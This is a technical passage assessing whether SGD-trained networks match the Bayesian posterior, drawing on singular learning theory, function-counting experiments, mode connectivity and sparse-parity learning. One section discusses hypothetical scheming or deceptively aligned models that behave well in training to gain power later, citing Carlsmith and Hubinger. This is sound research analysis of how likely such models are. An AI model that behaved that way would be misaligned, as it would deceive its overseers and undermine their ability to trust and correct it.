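The two-weight model also shows how this can change the function. Suppose the target is 0.02 instead of 1, the label noise has variance 1 and η = 0.1. Near u = v = 0, each step multiplies u + v by 1 + η(0.02 + ε), where ε is that step's label error. The average of this factor is 1.002, which suggests growth. But a long run multiplies many such factors together, so the average of their logarithms decides what typically happens, and that is approximately

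0.02η − η²/2 = 0.002 − 0.005 = −0.003

u + v typically halves about every 230 steps, and u − v shrinks faster. The model ends up computing f(x) = 0, even though moving away from zero in some direction would lower the average loss. For a small target c and label-noise variance σ², this collapse happens whenever ησ² exceeds 2c, where η is the step size. With η = 0.002, the same model would learn to multiply its input by about 0.019.

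The Bayesian posterior has no such threshold. With 100,000 examples of this kind, it puts nearly all its mass on multipliers close to 0.02, whereas SGD with η = 0.1 collapses however many examples there are. Strongly useful units do not collapse, because c is large for them. The threshold affects units whose contribution is small compared with the noise, and a large network may have few or many of these.

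### Does anything draw SGD to singular points?

A commenter on Erdil's post *My impression of singular learning theory* objects that the theory gives no mechanism for attracting SGD to singular points. The commenter can see why SGD would find broad basins, but not "weird points where many broad basins intersect". Erdil answers that SGD's stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−L/T) for some constant T, which already takes the whole geometry of the loss into account. He later accepts that the worst singularities dominate SGD's equilibrium when a fixed model gets unlimited data, but doubts that this predicts anything new about how networks learn. The exp(−L/T) result relies on uniform noise and enough time to reach equilibrium, both of which real SGD may lack.

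A second commenter offers a test case, the model described earlier whose perfect fits form the cross uv = 0. With L = u²v²/2 and a flat prior between −1 and 1, the posterior favours the crossing, but only slightly, because the crossing gains only through the log log n term in the free energy. With 100 million examples, about 47% of the posterior is still more than 0.1 away from the origin, and with 10¹⁶ examples, 24% is.

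Label noise attracts SGD to this crossing much more strongly. The imbalance u² − v² follows the same rule as before, so it shrinks to zero while uv stays near zero, and both weights approach zero. Without noise, a run with small steps stops wherever it meets an axis. The attraction depends on how the noise acts, not on the volume of good weights as in Watanabe's theory.

Erdil also asks why it matters which weights SGD picks if they all compute the same function. The second commenter replies that training stops after finitely many steps, so the functions computed by nearby weights matter too. If each weight is off by 0.01, a network near (0, 1) computes about 0.01x, while one near the crossing computes 0.0001x.

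Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, tested whether SGD finds the most degenerate minimum in models with one or two weights. Each model multiplies its input by a polynomial p(w) and learns from Gaussian inputs with noisy labels. Corlouer ran SGD from many random starting points and compared the endpoints with the Bayesian posterior.

| Loss landscape | What the SGD runs did | Where the posterior concentrates as n grows |
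|---|---|---|
| One weight; a quadratic valley and a flatter one | Nearly all left the quadratic valley for the flatter one | The flatter valley |
| One weight; two valleys flatter than quadratic, one more so | None left the less flat valley | The flattest valley |
| Two weights; a line of minima, quadratic across, containing a more degenerate point | Zigzagged along the line towards the point, slowing as they approached | The degenerate point |
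| Two weights; a similar line, but flatter than quadratic across | Stopped on reaching the line | The degenerate point |

In the first landscape, the fraction of runs still in the quadratic valley fell exponentially. A run escaped when a rare batch pushed it far up the side, where the steep gradient could throw it over the barrier on the next step. Escape required a large enough learning rate and a sharp enough valley, and a smaller batch helped only a little. Moving the valleys apart raised the barrier but made escape easier, because it also made the quadratic valley sharper. The posterior predicted where the runs would go, but not the shape of their distribution after 500 steps. Since escape depended mainly on the learning rate and sharpness, the curvature limit may explain it at least as well as a temperature does.

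In the second landscape, more runs ended in the flatter valley than in the other only because it is broader and more of the random starts fell into it. The result is therefore not evidence of agreement with the posterior. In the fourth, the runs remained spread along the whole line, although no barrier separated them from the degenerate point. This spread looked quite different from the posterior for 5,000 examples.

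*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* uses gradient noise to explain the sticking. Where p = 0, the noise is proportional to the slope of p and its covariance is proportional to the curvature matrix of the loss, so directions without curvature have no noise. In the third landscape, p has a nonzero slope across the line, so batches push a run off the line, where the gradient has a component towards the degenerate point. In the fourth, the slope of p is zero everywhere on the line. For example, if p = u²v, no batch can move a run that has reached u = 0.

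So degeneracy can attract SGD or trap it, depending on which directions still have noise. The experiments are too small to settle which happens more often in real networks. Their models have at most two weights and outputs that are linear in the input, and SGD might have escaped if Corlouer had run the simulations for longer. Carroll, who wrote an introduction to singular learning theory, also calls the theory's relation to SGD's dynamics an open question.

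A region may act as singular for SGD without being exactly singular. According to *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), this can happen when the differences in loss within the region are too small to stand out from the gradient noise. The learning rate and batch size would then determine which regions count as flat, whereas under the posterior the number of examples determines this.

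### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker propose a way to reconcile slow movement near degenerate points with a Bayesian equilibrium. They compare late training to a particle diffusing through a porous material such as soil, where low-loss weights are the pores. In open space, the particle's typical distance from its start grows as the square root of time. In a porous medium it grows more slowly, as

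R(t) ∝ t^(1/d_walk)

where d_walk, the walk dimension, is greater than 2. Two further quantities determine it. The volume of pore space within distance R is assumed to grow as R^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. The volume that the particle has visited grows as t^(d_s/2), which defines the spectral dimension d_s. If the particle fills the pore space it has reached, the two volumes are equal, and therefore

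d_walk = 2λ/d_s

They then assign each region an effective diffusion coefficient, D = ξ^(2 − d_walk), where ξ is the length scale over which small irregularities are averaged out. If SGD has a steady state in a region where D is constant, its distribution there is proportional to exp(−L/D), with their friction constant set to 1. With a flat prior, this is a tempered posterior with β = 1/(nD). They interpret D as a correction for accessibility, since it depends on how much of the available volume SGD visits.

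The derivation assumes large batches and small learning rates. It also assumes that the learning coefficient is constant within each region, so it does not apply at a transition between phases. Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to plain SGD, without Adam's adaptive step sizes.

It is doubtful that a single number D can replace the noise covariance. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that the covariance is proportional to the curvature matrix, which has almost all its eigenvalues near zero. They show that the distance between the covariance and a multiple of the identity goes to zero as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But both matrices shrink to zero, so this doesn't show that the noise becomes equal in all directions. If noise is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, that ratio stays the same when both components become a thousand times smaller. In their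 proof, a matrix of zeros would approximate the covariance better than the multiple of the identity does.

In the two-weight valley, the learning coefficient is 1/2 at every point of uv = 1, so D would be constant if d_s is, and the predicted steady state would be spread along the valley like the low-temperature posterior. Under label noise, SGD instead collapses to equal weights. Larger batches reduce the noise and delay the collapse but don't prevent it. The paper concedes that label noise could keep SGD out of equilibrium.

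Using λ as the dimension of the pore space is also questionable, because λ measures how volume shrinks with the loss tolerance, not with distance. In a completely flat region, a particle diffuses freely, so its walk dimension is 2, and the volume within distance R grows as R^d, where d is the number of weights. But λ is zero there, so the formula would give a walk dimension of zero.

According to the proposal, a run stays in a degenerate region for a long time because there is a lot of low-loss space to move through. With uniform noise, this mechanism leads to the ordinary posterior. Corlouer's runs instead stayed where they were because the noise vanished, and such runs need not end up distributed like any posterior.

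### What the porous-diffusion experiments test

To test the law of motion, Hennick and De Baerdemacker tracked how far the weights of various networks moved. They estimated λ by sampling, then obtained d_s by fitting a straight line with slope d_s/(2λ) to log R against log t. The lines explained at least 98% of the variance in the three small language models and three image classifiers they list. This good fit does not test the estimate of λ, because doubling the estimate would double d_s and leave the line unchanged. They also check the predicted inequality d_s ≤ λ, but under this procedure it only means that the slope is at most 1/2.

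The slopes were 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49 in the language models, which the experiment trained for another 1,000 steps after their original training had finished. In the image classifiers they were 0.004 or less. At a slope of 0.004, the displacement grows by only 3% between step 1 and step 2,000, so those networks were barely moving and almost any law of slow growth would fit.

The MNIST experiments include a comparison that gives more independent evidence because it does not use a fitted d_s. For fully connected networks trained by SGD with large batches and small learning rates, the estimated learning coefficient λ correlated strongly with the total distance the weights moved. The correlation was not strong for Adam, and the estimator of λ is sensitive to batch size.

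To study the steady state, the researchers trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, differing only in their random starts, to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. They discarded runs that had not converged, grouped the remaining solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of an approximate posterior sampled by SGLD. Without tempering, SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the shares nearly matched, with a relative entropy of 0.009.

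However, the reference sample depended on SGD, because the SGLD chains started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest learning coefficient. If chains rarely cross between clusters, the posterior shares partly reflect where the chains started.

They also chose ξ by how well the theoretical distribution matched the SGD runs. When there are few clusters, adjusting one number can improve that match a lot. With two clusters, raising both shares to the same power and rescaling them can reproduce any target split in which the same cluster has the larger share. Squaring turns an 80–20 split into 94–6, and taking square roots turns it into 67–33.

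The choice of ξ can reverse the predicted effect of degeneracy. Suppose two regions have d_s = 20 and learning coefficients of 30 and 40, which gives walk dimensions of 3 and 4. With ξ = 2, D is 0.5 in the more degenerate region and 0.25 in the other. With ξ = 0.5, the values are 2 and 4, so the more degenerate region is now colder. The paper's claim that a low learning coefficient goes with a high D therefore holds only if ξ is greater than 1.

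The theorem describes the distribution inside a region with constant D, but the experiment compares shares between clusters. A better test would start the sampler independently of SGD, fix ξ using runs at one learning rate, and predict the cluster shares at another.

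## Experiments comparing trained networks with random and posterior samples

In the half-moons experiment, the posterior sampler started from SGD's own solutions. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by sampling the posterior without using a trained network. Their tasks have two classes, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label a test set of 100 images, and each labelling counts as a different function. A large enough network could produce any of them while still fitting the training data.

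### Counting functions

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They ran the training a million times from random starting weights and recorded the labels each trained network gave to 100 test images.

Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so they replaced the network with the Gaussian process that it approaches as its layers widen. With squared loss, the posterior over the 100 test outputs is a Gaussian with a known formula. They drew the outputs a million times and kept only their signs, so that each draw gave one function.

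The SGD and posterior samples had 913 functions in common, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. A function's probabilities under SGD and the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

Classifiers more often train with cross-entropy loss, for which the posterior has no exact formula. In those experiments, Mingard and colleagues used an approximation called expectation propagation to estimate the posterior probability of each function the optimiser found. They also tested convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), a recurrent network on film reviews, and a fully connected network on a small data set about the ionosphere. The optimiser and posterior probabilities were correlated in every case, though less tightly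 than in the main experiment. For one convolutional network trained with squared loss, a single function made up over 99% of both samples.

The table shows how much of each distribution falls on functions that appeared in both samples, for four experiments with squared loss.

| Task and optimiser | Share of training runs | Share of posterior draws |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits, SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% |
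| The same, with 20% of training labels randomised | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews, Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% |

Limited sampling may explain some of the missing overlap. The film-review comparison, for instance, had only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior draws, which would miss many functions if the probability were spread widely across them.

With randomised labels, SGD found nearly all the functions that the posterior favours, but three-quarters of its runs ended in functions that never appeared among the posterior draws. Limited sampling cannot easily explain such a one-sided mismatch. SGD's test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues suggest that when a few functions have enormously more volume than the rest, volume outweighs every other influence on training. Corrupted labels flatten the posterior, so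 the other influences have a visible effect. Using fewer examples also weakened the match. With 1,000 clean digits, only about 40% of runs with the optimiser Adagrad ended in functions from the posterior sample.

### Differences between optimisers

The posterior does not depend on the optimiser, so if two optimisers produce different distributions over functions, at least one of those distributions does not match the posterior. With cross-entropy and batches of 128, the average error on the digit task was 2.63% for Adagrad, 2.20% for Adam, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSprop. All four are variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight.

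Batch size mattered about as much. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate at the larger size lowered it to 2.14%. With squared loss, larger batches instead gave lower error. Training with Adam for another 64 epochs after the network had fitted the data reduced the error from 2.20% to about 1.7% and brought Adam's function probabilities closer to the posterior's.

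Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order and conclude that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, through the prior it induces over functions. The gap between 2.63% and 1.02% error is small compared with the 50% error that random labelling would give, but choosing the better optimiser would still more than halve the number of mistakes.

### Does the design favour agreement?

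Expectation propagation tends to underestimate probabilities, so Mingard and colleagues multiplied the estimates by 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. Multiplying every estimate for a system by the same number cannot create a correlation, but it can hide an error in the overall scale. The cross-entropy experiments are therefore evidence of which functions are more probable than others, but only weak evidence of how probable each one is. The squared-loss experiments needed no such correction.

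A smaller experiment also avoids the Gaussian process. Its network takes seven binary inputs, so a function can be specified by listing its outputs for all 128 possible inputs. The researchers drew random weights ten billion times and kept the networks that were right on 32 training inputs, which samples the true posterior of a finite network. The frequencies with which SGD found functions were again similar in size to the posterior probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most probable function about twice as often as posterior sampling did. To make this sampling feasible, the researchers chose target functions that random networks compute fairly often, so the result provides little evidence about targets that are improbable under the prior.

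The small test set is a more serious concern. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different digit images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for individual images accurately predicts the probability of a whole function. Most of those rates were tiny, so the agreement over 913 functions mostly reflects agreement about how often the networks get a few hard images wrong.

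Suppose that ten of the test images are hard and that networks always classify the rest correctly. Posterior networks get each hard image wrong 10% of the time and trained networks 20% of the time, independently. Trained networks then make twice as many errors on average. Yet for any function with at most four errors, the probabilities under training and under the posterior differ by less than a factor of eight, and 97% of training runs produce such a function. On a logarithmic plot covering many orders of magnitude, this would look like good agreement.

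If the test set were ten times larger, with the same proportion of hard images, the probability of making no errors would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵ under the posterior and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after training. These probabilities would differ by a factor of over 100,000, even though the difference in error rates would be unchanged. Whether the probabilities agree within a factor of ten therefore depends partly on the size of the test set. Larger sets are impractical for this method because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

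The comparison can still detect some differences. The researchers also sampled functions from the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of an extremely wide network with tiny steps. The average error of these functions, 1.69%, was between the posterior's and SGD's. But even ten million samples missed functions that accounted for 34% of SGD's runs, while the functions missed by the posterior sample accounted for 2.3%. Similar error rates therefore do not guarantee as much overlap as in the main experiment, and the posterior matched SGD's functions more closely here than an idealised theory of the training itself did.

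Most runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data, so these results don't require SGD to have reached equilibrium. Mingard and colleagues compare their result to one in evolutionary biology, where a search tends to first reach the RNA structures that random sampling produces most often. By analogy, a function that occupies a large volume of weight space may also have a large basin of attraction. If this explains the results, the posterior predicts which functions runs reach first, even though the runs haven't explored the alternatives.

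### Random search for networks that fit

If the architecture explains generalisation, networks found without gradients should generalise too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this with several gradient-free optimisers in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*. The simplest, guess and check, draws random weights until a network fits the training data. This samples exactly from the posterior as Mingard and colleagues define it, without a Gaussian-process approximation, but it works only for very small data sets. If a random network has an even chance of getting each binary label right, it fits 10 examples about once in a thousand draws and 100 examples about once in 10³⁰.

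With few training examples, the gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues also showed that some solutions fit the training data but generalise poorly. They used a loss that favoured errors on five test examples, and SGD found networks that fit 11 examples and got those five wrong, though ordinary training does not lead to such networks.

In an earlier experiment, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained the image classifier VGG13 with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. The trained networks all generalised far better than a linear model, although their accuracy differed. These experiments, too, compare only accuracy.

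Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison between random search and SGD with networks of different widths and depths, and reached a different conclusion. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in Chiang and colleagues' procedure. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, random search generalised worse than gradient descent, and the gap was largest in wide networks. Extra width helped gradient descent but not random search. Extra depth harmed both, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the architecture, but they treat this result cautiously because other work usually finds that depth helps.

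Alexander and colleagues then proved that width can harm random search. Their model multiplies several weight matrices together and has to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the unknown matrix's entries. As the inner layers widen, the entries of a random product become independent Gaussians. Measuring some combinations of independent Gaussians gives no information about perpendicular combinations, as in the linear regression with two weights. Random search therefore predicts the perpendicular combinations no better than a random draw that ignores the data. The proof also covers a version of the model with tanh and similar activations.

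In one set of experiments, a model with two weight matrices had to recover 5 × 5 rank-one matrices from 15 measurements. Random search got worse as width increased, while gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations.

Depth had the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep random product that fits the measurements is likely to be close to a rank-one target. The theorem on depth covers linear networks with a rank-one target, the kind that a deep prior favours. The theorem on width is also limited, because it fixes the allowed training error before the width grows. Allowing less error at each width might restore good generalisation.

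The two methods also differ in the scale of their weights, because gradient descent starts from much smaller weights than random search draws. In the result that Alexander and colleagues cite for gradient descent, the variance of the starting weights must shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5), where k is the width. If gradient descent started from the random-search prior, a very wide network would train almost like a linear model, and the unmeasured combinations would keep their random starting values. Gradient descent should then generalise as badly as random search. Its advantage here therefore seems to depend on the starting scale, which also determined whether diagonal linear networks learned sparse solutions.

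Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for random weights. They consider networks with max(0, ·) activations and draw the weights uniformly from all settings within fixed bounds that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d computes the correct function, one can embed it in a larger network of width W and depth D in a great many ways. Since weights are continuous, an exact embedding has no volume, so the proof also has to show that slightly perturbed copies still compute nearly the same function. The volume of these copies outweighs that of solutions that generalise badly once there are enough examples. The share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

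wdWD/n

The number of weights in the large network grows as W²D, so for small w and d this bound can be much better than one based on the number of weights. In practice, the constants and logarithms matter. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, with ten inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, the large network has about nine million weights, and the detailed formula gives no useful bound until there are more than seven million examples, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

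Madhow and Wang also allow corrupted labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes roughly Wε. For a network of width 1,000, it is informative only if far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. It therefore does not explain why the posterior in Mingard and colleagues' experiment had an error of only 5.8% with 20% of the labels randomised.

The two theories are compatible because Madhow and Wang's bound gets weaker as W grows, and Alexander and colleagues let the width go to infinity while holding the number of measurements fixed. Together they show that whether random networks that fit the data generalise depends on the prior, the target and how much data there is for a given width.

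### Removing the noise, and sampling a real posterior

Random search removes the gradient, the step size and the path. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues removed only the randomness, and matched SGD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with full-batch training. Plain full-batch training reached about 75% accuracy after 300 steps, whereas SGD reached about 96% in the same number of passes through the data. To close the gap, they trained for longer, clipped large gradients and added a penalty on the size of the gradient. The penalty imitates a bias that SGD with finite steps already has, so they replaced part of the optimiser's influence instead of removing it.

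In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as a particle rolling without friction over the loss surface. After each long roll, the method accepts or rejects the new position. This correction means that the run samples the exact posterior if it continues for long enough. Each step uses the full training set, so the team needed 512 specialised processors to sample modern networks on CIFAR-10 and other benchmarks.

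Averaging predictions over the posterior samples gave higher test accuracy than either a single SGD-trained network or an average of several. On CIFAR-10, two independent runs of the Hamiltonian sampler chose the same label for about 94% of test images, while an average of SGD-trained networks matched the Hamiltonian average on about 92%. SGD's solutions therefore came close to the posterior, but not as close as the two Hamiltonian runs came to each other. The sampler explored the space of functions well but the space of weights less well, so it may have missed some regions of the posterior.

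The two methods differed more on altered images. When noise or blur corrupted the test images, the posterior average often did worse than an ordinary trained network. In a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues trace much of this to input directions that do not vary in the training data. If a pixel is always black, the training data provide no information about the weights attached to it, so those weights stay as random in the posterior as in the prior, whereas weight decay during ordinary training shrinks them towards zero. This has no effect on clean test images in which the pixel is still black, but if corruption brightens the pixel, the random weights add noise to the prediction.

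### Copying a run partway through training

Another way to test the influence of noise is to stop a run partway, make two copies, and continue them with different random batches. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) did this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. At the end of training, they measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If the error rises in the middle, a barrier separates the copies and they lie in different valleys.

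For standard image classifiers, copies made at the start of training usually ended in different valleys. Copies made slightly later ended in the same valley, although different noise still led them to different weights. On CIFAR-10, the copies had to share about the first 3% of training to reach the same valley for ResNet-20, and 1.5% for VGG-16. For a larger network on ImageNet, they had to share about 20%. Copies of a small network trained on MNIST reached the same valley even when they separated at the start.

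Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, tested whether two copies of a network can reach different solutions even with the same batch noise. They trained both copies of ResNet-20 or VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights, and at a chosen step added a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ to one copy's weights. If they did this early, the copies ended up with a high barrier between them and disagreed on many test images, but if they did it later, the copies stayed close. The transition came at around step 2,500 for VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 for ResNet-20.

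Early training is therefore chaotic in the physicist's sense, and a tiny difference in the weights can lead training into a different valley even when the sequence of batches is identical. Zhou and colleagues show that training amplifies almost any early difference, whereas Frankle and colleagues' result alone might suggest that differences in batch noise push runs apart.

Zhou and colleagues found that the tangent kernel keeps changing after the chaotic period, but only within a narrow range of directions. The earlier they switched from normal training to training a linear approximation of the network, the worse the final network performed. So a run can settle into its valley long before it has learned its final function.

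A barrier can separate two settings of the weights that compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Swapping the two units changes the weights but not the function. Halfway along the straight line between the two settings, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every x and the line crosses a high barrier. The disagreement on test images in Zhou and colleagues' experiment therefore matters because it shows that the functions differed as well as the weights.

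Two independent draws from a posterior will usually be different functions, so disagreement between training runs is not evidence against the claim that SGD samples from the posterior. Testing that claim requires comparing how often runs reach each function with that function's posterior probability, as Mingard and colleagues did.

### Similar test scores, different behaviour

Networks can agree closely on ordinary test data and differ greatly on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another. They repeated this 100 times, changing only the random initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

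On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences where word overlap is misleading. One type swaps subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this type ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models had apparently learned to rely almost entirely on shared words, while others took more account of word order, and this difference did not show up in their accuracy on ordinary sentences.

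Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, connect this variation to valleys. They found that language models trained further on the same task fall into groups. Straight lines between models in the same group cross no barrier, whereas lines between groups do. The groups also learned different things, judging by their behaviour on specially designed sentences. Models in one group largely ignore word order, while those in another rely on rough rules about syntax.

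This limits what can be concluded from Mingard and colleagues' experiment. Their test images come from the same source as the training images, and many of McCoy and colleagues' models might also look almost identical if tested only on inputs like their training data. The posterior could predict behaviour on ordinary inputs very well and still be wrong about how often training produces each way of handling unfamiliar ones. It might also predict those proportions correctly. The BERT experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it has no posterior to compare with.

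### Counting arguments and path dependence

Some arguments in AI safety depend on which of many well-fitting solutions training finds. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines the worry that a model might scheme, meaning that it behaves well during training only because it has a goal of its own and expects good behaviour to help it gain power later. One reason for the worry is a counting argument: many different goals could lead a capable model to scheme, but few match what its developers intended, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which the large number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously but not a basis for calculating its probability.

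Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise, because functions that fit the training data but fail on new data vastly outnumber those that succeed on both. Such a count is a poor guide to the digit experiment, where SGD averaged fewer than two errors on the 100 test images, although only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible labellings has three errors or fewer.

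This is a strong objection to giving every function equal weight, but it leaves open a version of the argument that measures the volume of weights instead, as the posterior does. Hubinger makes an argument closer to this version in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), for the case where the training path does not matter. He argues that training would favour simple models, and that a deceptive model can have whichever long-term goal is simplest to represent, whereas an honest one has to represent the intended goal. Making this a prediction from the posterior would require knowing how much volume each kind of model occupies. Mingard and colleagues' result cannot provide these volumes, because it concerns labels for 100 images, and a deceptive model would by assumption give the same answers as an honest one wherever training checks them.

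In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) ask how much a model's final behaviour depends on the details of training. If path dependence is low, researchers can predict the outcome by comparing finished solutions, for example by their simplicity. If it is high, they have to follow what the model learns first, and an intervention early in training might change its eventual goals.

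Path dependence and departure from the posterior can each occur without the other. In the linear regression example, each run's outcome depended on its random start, yet the outcomes together followed the posterior exactly. By contrast, an optimiser might learn the same function every time even though the posterior gives that function a low probability. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models are evidence of variation between runs. The posterior is the same for Adam and RMSprop, so their different error rates on the digits are evidence of departure from it.

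Variation between training runs and differences between the optimiser and the posterior both matter for safety. If a dangerous disposition appears in 1% of runs, testing one model provides little evidence about the next, whether or not the posterior also assigns that disposition a probability of 1%. If the posterior assigns it 1% but a particular optimiser produces it in 20% of runs, an argument based on volume would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

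The experiments support using the posterior as a rough guide to common behaviour on inputs like the training data, particularly when a few functions dominate. They don't justify using it to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour, or of a goal that affects behaviour only in situations absent from training. A more relevant test would repeat McCoy and colleagues' experiment with a prior fixed in advance and a model small enough for reliable posterior sampling. It would compare how often trained networks and posterior samples handle the misleading sentences in each way.

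## Tasks that Bayesian inference can learn and gradient training cannot reach

The experiments comparing trained networks with the posterior use tasks that networks learn easily, such as telling odd digits from even ones. Trained networks and the posterior can differ much more on tasks where a modest number of examples determines the answer but finding it takes an enormous number of steps.

The information-theoretic difficulty of a task is the number of examples a learner with unlimited time would need. Its computational difficulty is the number of steps needed to find the answer. Both limit SGD, but only the information-theoretic difficulty limits ideal Bayesian inference, because the posterior is defined whether or not anyone can calculate it.

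### Six relevant bits out of a hundred

Suppose each input is a random string of 100 bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of six of them. The label is then −1 when an odd number of those six bits are −1. This is called a sparse parity, and the learner has to find out which six bits matter.

There are 1,192,052,400 ways to choose six bits from 100. A wrong choice gives the correct label on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. On average, about one wrong choice remains after 30 noise-free examples, and about 0.001 after 40.

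A Bayesian neural network needs more examples than a learner that considers only parities, because its prior also covers other functions. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that a random network's chance of correlating substantially with a given sparse parity shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits. If the networks that compute the parity have a prior probability of 2^(−P), they dominate the posterior after about P examples, because each example rules out about half of the networks that fitted the earlier ones by luck. Suppose a network has six hidden units and computes the parity only if each of its 600 incoming weights is within a particular tenth of its prior range. P is then about 600 × log₂ 10, or 2,000.

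Gradient training needs far more examples. Barak and colleagues consider a single hidden unit, max(0, w·x), whose weights all start equal. It learns by increasing the correlation between its output and the label. With 101 input bits (an odd number avoids ties), the average gradient is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for a relevant weight and 7 × 10⁻⁷ for an irrelevant one. But on a single example, the gradient for each weight is +1 or −1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Averaging over about 3.2 billion examples would only reduce the random error to the size of the average gradient for a relevant weight.

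### The statistical-query bound

A different network might have a stronger signal, so a general bound has to cover every average that a learner could compute. In the statistical-query model, the learner chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all inputs, with an error of up to τ. It sees only these averages, not individual examples. A gradient is an average of this kind.

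Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the learner's function can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. If the true parity is not among these, the learner may receive the same answer as it would for random labels. A query with τ = 0.01 therefore eliminates at most 10,000 candidates, and eliminating all 1.19 billion takes about 119,000 queries. With τ = 0.001, about 1,200 queries could be enough, but estimating each average that accurately takes around a million examples instead of 10,000. In general, Barak and colleagues give the bound as

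T/τ² ≥ constant × N^k

where T is the number of queries, N is the number of input bits and k is the number of relevant ones.

The bound does not apply to learners that process examples individually. Each noise-free example gives one linear equation modulo 2 about which bits matter. Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly once there are slightly more than 100 of them. This method fails if some labels are wrong, and researchers believe every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows like N to a power proportional to k.

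The bound also does not strictly apply to SGD. It allows for errors chosen to mislead the learner, whereas SGD's errors come from random sampling. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) shows that this difference can make the bound far too pessimistic. In one of its examples, the label is a copy of one unknown input bit. The statistical-query bound implies that the work required grows as a power of N, but SGD on a suitable two-layer network finds the bit in about log N steps.

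### How SGD learns small parities

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary training does learn small parities. They tested inputs of N = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, with 15 network configurations and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as N to a power proportional to k, close to the statistical-query limit, but it grew more steeply for larger inputs.

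In most runs the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that SGD did not find the answer by wandering at random, as Langevin dynamics might, even though the sudden fall looks like the result of such a search. A random search is most likely to succeed on its earliest attempts, but none of a million training runs succeeded early. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and little on the random batches. Making the network wider eventually stopped helping, whereas it should keep speeding up a random search.

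They found a steadier mechanism in a simplified network, which multiplies together k linear functions of separate blocks of inputs. If all the weights start at 1 and training follows the exact average gradient, each relevant weight w grows at the rate

dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 6, solving this equation shows that the first doubling of w takes 15/16 of the time until w becomes infinite. During most of that time, the many irrelevant weights keep the predictions close to chance. The relevant weights therefore grow continuously, without noise, while the error hardly changes.

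### Noise or a weak signal?

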